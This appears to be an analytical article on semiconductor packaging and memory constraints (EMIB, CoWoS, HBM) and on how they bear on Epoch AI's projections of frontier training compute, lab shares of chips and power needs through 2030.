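Intel's EMIB is the main alternative to TSMC's CoWoS. Like CoWoS-L, it connects dies through small silicon bridges, but Intel embeds the bridges in the substrate, so the package needs no interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical wires through the bridges. Intel is aiming it particularly at Google's and Amazon's custom chips.

Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes EMIB as proven and already in commercial use, with an opportunity to grow because CoWoS capacity is short and package failures are expensive. The report still ranks TSMC ahead in high-volume production and maturity. Customers who choose EMIB also take some risk. When an analyst asked in October whether TSMC would step in if a rival failed to deliver, Wei did not answer directly and said only that his priority was getting customers' products to market.

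Designers can also send work to outside packaging firms. ASE and its subsidiary SPIL have packaged chips for TSMC's customers before, and AsiaAI.FYI reports that Amkor and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC are now receiving orders that TSMC lacks the capacity to fill. In July, Flora Wang of DIGITIMES reported that outside firms were speeding up their expansion.

So far these routes handle TSMC's overflow and some custom chips, while most leading accelerators still depend on CoWoS. They also don't increase the supply of memory, since a chip needs the same HBM whoever packages it.

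### The fear of building too much

Memory makers have repeatedly expanded during shortages, and their new factories have then opened at the same time and pushed prices down. *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS analysis (Howell, 2026), identifies future overcapacity as a risk of the present boom. Investors were already worried in July, when *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that a rally in memory shares had stalled.

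This history makes suppliers cautious. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, says that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity". IDC (2026) believes the big memory makers are deliberately putting profit ahead of volume, which would prolong the shortage even where they could afford to build more capacity.

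SK Hynix can afford its planned investment. Its third-quarter operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, about twice what it plans to invest in the whole year. It intends to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, another memory company. It will invest considerably more in 2027 but may change the scale and timing.

Packaging capacity could also exceed demand. Counterpoint Research expects more than 130 million AI accelerators to ship over the next five years, or about 26 million a year. At 16 packages per wafer and a 98% yield, that would take about 138,000 CoWoS wafers a month, close to TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026. If the average package were twice as large, it would take 276,000, more than the 260,000 reportedly planned for 2028. Shipments will probably be above average in the later years, but whether the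 2028 capacity proves too high depends heavily on how fast package sizes increase.

TSMC tries to limit the risk by checking that its customers can use what they order. It has sent staff to American data centres to inspect construction and power supplies, and Wei reported in October that the results were good.

Investors are less confident. In late October SK Hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, even after rising 10.9% on the day it reported record results. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that delays in building data centres and doubts about returns will slow AI spending. The Bank of Korea estimated that month that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if the big American technology companies cut back.

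## What the limits imply for the growth of training compute

In an August 2024 study, Epoch AI's median estimate was that the supply of chips would allow a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at the existing trend of 4.1 times a year would lead to only about 2 × 10^29. Epoch therefore expected training compute to keep growing on trend through the decade, even though packaging and memory were already limiting chip output.

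### The 2024 projection step by step

Epoch AI assumed that GPU output would grow by 30–100% a year, in line with recent and planned growth in packaging and HBM, and that chips would get 44% faster each year. Under these assumptions, the total computing power of the chips made each year would be 1.9 to 2.9 times that of the year before.

The study then capped this growth by the supply of wafers. Epoch expected factories to produce 10–37 million leading-edge wafers in total by 2030, with about 20% going to data-centre GPUs. The cap had no significant effect on the result because, by a rough calculation, the GPUs would need fewer wafers than that share. If makers shipped 2 million H100s in 2024 and raised output by 60% a year, they would have made about 53 million by the end of 2029. At Epoch's figure of 28 good H100 dies per wafer, those chips would take 1.9 million wafers, and 20% of the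 projected total is 2–7.4 million.

Packaging and memory therefore entered the projection only through the assumed growth rate. Epoch did not count CoWoS wafers or HBM stacks separately.

Epoch then estimated how much of the world's stock of chips one training run could use. It thought a single lab might hold 10–40% of the chips and would use about 80% of its own for training. Its best guess was that the largest run would use 26% of the world total. It expected runs to last two to nine months.

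The 80% figure assumes that a lab splits its computing power evenly between training and serving users in 2029. If training compute then grows fourfold in 2030, and the lab uses as much compute for serving as it used for training the year before, training takes 80% of the total. The argument is partly circular, because the share depends on the growth it helps to predict. If training compute only doubled, its share would be two thirds.

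The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run. Using the speed and utilisation in Epoch's notes, the arithmetic is:

**10^8 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 1.1 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9 × 10^29 FLOP**

The speed is the H100's 8-bit peak, and the run achieves 40% of it. Epoch gives no single run length for the median, so the 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or a little over four months, is simply the length that makes the figures agree. The same calculation gives plausible lengths for both ends of Epoch's 80% interval:

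| Case | H100-equivalents in one run | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 20 million | 1 × 10^29 | 2.4 months |
| Median | 100 million | 9 × 10^29 | 4.3 months |
| High end | 400 million | 5 × 10^30 | 5.9 months |
| On-trend run | 16 million | 2 × 10^29 | 6 months |

Even the low-end estimate includes enough chips for the on-trend training run, and it falls short only because it assumes they run for less time. So in 2024 the argument about packaging and memory implied a ceiling on training compute that was probably some way above the trend.

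Epoch also calculated that the range would rise to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP if TSMC gave all its capacity at N5 and below to GPUs and nothing else was scarce. GPUs' share of the wafers would rise fivefold, from 20% to 100%, but the low end of the range would rise tenfold. The rest of the increase presumably comes from removing the packaging and memory limits on growth.

### How training compute can outgrow chip output

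If chip output at most doubles each year, training compute can grow fourfold only with help from elsewhere. Epoch's assumptions allow a rough breakdown of the growth from Llama 3.1 405B to a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run in 2030, with the number of chips making up whatever the other factors leave:

| Source of growth | Each year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.44 times | 8.9 times |
| 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | one doubling | 2 times |
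| Longer runs | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| More chips in the run | 2.1 times | about 90 times |
| All together | 4.1 times | about 4,800 times |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, so a 90-fold increase means about 1.4 million chips of the 2030 generation. If the world's stock of chips grows by 60% a year, it will be 17 times larger after six years, and the largest run's share of that stock will have to rise about fivefold. If the stock grows by 30% a year, the share will have to rise nearly 19-fold. Meta's 16,000 GPUs were about 0.5–1% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2024, so even with 30% growth the largest run would use 9–20%, below Epoch's 26%.

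Some of these gains can't continue for long. The switch to 8-bit arithmetic happens only once, and current figures for H100-equivalents already include it, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines the unit by 8-bit speed. In 2024 Epoch left out a further switch to 4-bit training because it was unclear whether it would work in practice.

The length of training runs is also approaching a practical limit. A lab that trains one model for too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms, so runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has multiplied by 1.4 each year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, a lab that wants to increase its training compute fivefold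 each year will have to increase its cluster's computing power fivefold each year, instead of about 3.6-fold.

Chips should keep improving beyond 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50-fold improvement, enough for more than ten years at 44% a year. But part of the gain per chip comes from putting more silicon in each package. As the previous section showed, a B300 provides 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, but a CoWoS wafer of B300s provides only a third more than a wafer of H100s. Where packaging is the binding constraint, the gain per wafer is the relevant one.

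### What the extra spending on memory buys

Memory has made up a growing share of chip costs. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Chip designers spent $1.08 on memory for every dollar they spent on other components at the start of this period, and $1.70 at the end. If the ratio had stayed the same, component spending at the end of 2025 would have been 23% lower.

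Buyers pay for the designer's profit as well as the components, so the effect on chip prices is smaller. Computing power has still become cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. More expensive memory has probably reduced these gains.

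Extra memory helps a chip serve users but doesn't raise its peak speed, so an H200 counts as only one H100-equivalent. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A lab could use this gain to serve the same users with fewer chips and use the rest for training, or it could serve more users instead.

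### How many chips one lab can use

The 2024 projection overestimated the largest lab's share. Epoch's best guess was 33%, based on Google's stock of chips. Google still owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but by its own account about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, and its research lab, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with uses such as recommendations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the most computing power at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million, though the intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap widely. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide, so OpenAI's share was about 11%.

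OpenAI also used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Replacing 33% with 11% and 80% with 50% lowers Epoch's median of 100 million H100-equivalents for one run to about 21 million, barely more than the on-trend run needs.

*AI in 2030* gives a reason to expect labs to keep using similar amounts of compute for training and for serving users. A better-trained model needs less compute to give an answer of the same quality, and the evidence so far suggests that ten times more training compute can reduce the compute needed per answer by about a factor of ten. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for serving could therefore get the same results by using 10 for each. This makes it less likely that serving will crowd out training altogether,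 but it doesn't support the 80% figure in the 2024 projection.

Labs already have access to enough chips for much larger training runs, but they need those chips for experiments and for paying customers. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running for six months at 40% of its peak, it could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Even if training compute grew fivefold a year from Llama 3.1, the largest runs of 2026 would need only about 10^27 FLOP.

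The largest labs have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Labs can also grow without TSMC packaging more chips, by taking over chips that others have already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

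OpenAI and Anthropic can't expand their computing power faster than the world's total for long. Together they used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch works through a case in which they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples, which takes them to about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grew by 2.5 times a year instead, they would reach that share in three years.

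After that, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as total supply. Even with performance per dollar rising by 49% a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep quadrupling compute. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch suggests for 2027, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

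### Whether power or chips run short first

Epoch expected electricity to limit training before chips did. It calculated that training Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts, and that a 2030 training run that kept to the growth trend would need about 6 gigawatts, even with more efficient chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs. Its best guess was that the American company with the most power available could find about 8 gigawatts for one run by spreading it over several sites. That would be enough for about 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP, less than a third of what Epoch's median estimate of chip supply would allow.

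Converting chip counts into power shows the same gap. An H100 draws about 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If efficiency improves fourfold by 2030, 100 million H100-equivalents will need about 42 GW, close to the top of Epoch's 2–45 GW range.

In January 2026, Wei relayed cloud companies' complaint that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck, which seems to contradict this order. Wei sells silicon, so his account isn't independent evidence. His account and Epoch's forecast also cover different dates, so chips could be the tighter limit in 2026 and power in 2030.

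Power may have been less of an obstacle than Epoch expected, for reasons that Epoch itself gave. It noted that many companies can build power stations, and that gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. Even if AI developers paid for the plants themselves, power would cost only about 40% as much as the GPUs in 2030. *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, while a new TSMC factory takes three to five years to reach full output. Grid connections are slower, with an average wait of five years in the United States when Epoch wrote. OpenAI nevertheless went from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later, and its internal forecasts show more than 10 GW in 2027.

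### The outlook from late 2026

*AI in 2030* forecasts that the trend will continue, with training runs reaching about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and drawing about 10 GW. It lists chip production as a possible obstacle but finds no clear sign that this will stop the growth. But it also reports that the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed computing power, which was growing by 2.3 times a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, and outpaced installed computing power only by using a larger share of it, one run would need 40% of the world's capacity after five years. At fivefold growth, it would need more than all of it.

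Longer runs and 8-bit arithmetic make the trend easier to sustain. A six-month run in 8-bit would get about five times as much computation from each H100 as Meta got when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, though labs can make this gain only once. If the runs of 2025 had not yet made any of it, the 40% would fall to about 8%.

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects growth to slow for another reason. Buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns from each stage before paying for the next, so every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. If the earlier trend continued, one lab would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch's best guess is 2035.

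So far investors have been less cautious than this argument assumes. It is based on OpenAI's spending on computing power growing 2.2 times a year, but the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The argument may still hold for the later stages, where growth depends on new factories. Epoch also expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for a year or two after a lab's total computing power slowed its growth, because the lab could use a larger share of that power for them.

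By November 2026, Epoch's estimate for the growth of training compute since 2020 had risen to five times a year. Growth at that rate from Llama 3.1 would lead to about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, three times the earlier figure. A six-month run of that size would need 47 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's 2024 median for chip supply was more than four times the number needed under the old trend, but is only one and a half times the number needed under the new one.

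The supply of chips has grown more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI finds that the world's total stock of AI computing power has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but this includes a surge in 2023. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate continues, the growth of the stock will settle towards it. The rate is within the range of 1.9 to 2.9 that Epoch's assumptions implied in 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

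TSMC's reported packaging plans would slow growth further. In 2025 the industry added about 13 million H100-equivalents, 2.7 times as many as in 2024, while average CoWoS capacity roughly doubled. Each wafer therefore yielded about 30% more computing power. The table below assumes that this gain continues every year, that packaging remains the limit, and that TSMC adds another 60,000 wafers a month in 2029, as it reportedly plans to do in 2028:

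| Year | Average CoWoS wafers per month | New H100-equivalents | Growth in new computing power | Total sold by year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,000 | 13 million | 2.7 times | 20 million |
| 2026 | 100,000 | 32 million | 2.4 times | 52 million |
| 2027 | 165,000 | 69 million | 2.1 times | 121 million |
| 2028 | 230,000 | 125 million | 1.8 times | 247 million |
| 2029 | 290,000 | 205 million | 1.6 times | 452 million |

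This rough calculation ignores chips that wear out or are waiting for installation. A shortage of memory or N3 wafers would lower the totals. TSMC has repeatedly raised its plans, and another increase would raise the totals.

If the world had 452 million H100-equivalents and one training run used 26% of them, as Epoch once assumed, the run could reach about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP in six months. If a developer had OpenAI's 2025 share of the total and put half of its computing power into a single run, that run would reach 3 × 10^29 FLOP, or 1.6 × 10^29 if experiments took half of that computing power.

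Fourfold annual growth in training compute to 2030 therefore looks possible for a developer with roughly the share of the world's AI computing power that OpenAI has now. At fivefold growth, one run would need about 20 GW of electricity and about 10% of the world's AI computing power, nearly the share that OpenAI had for all purposes in 2025.
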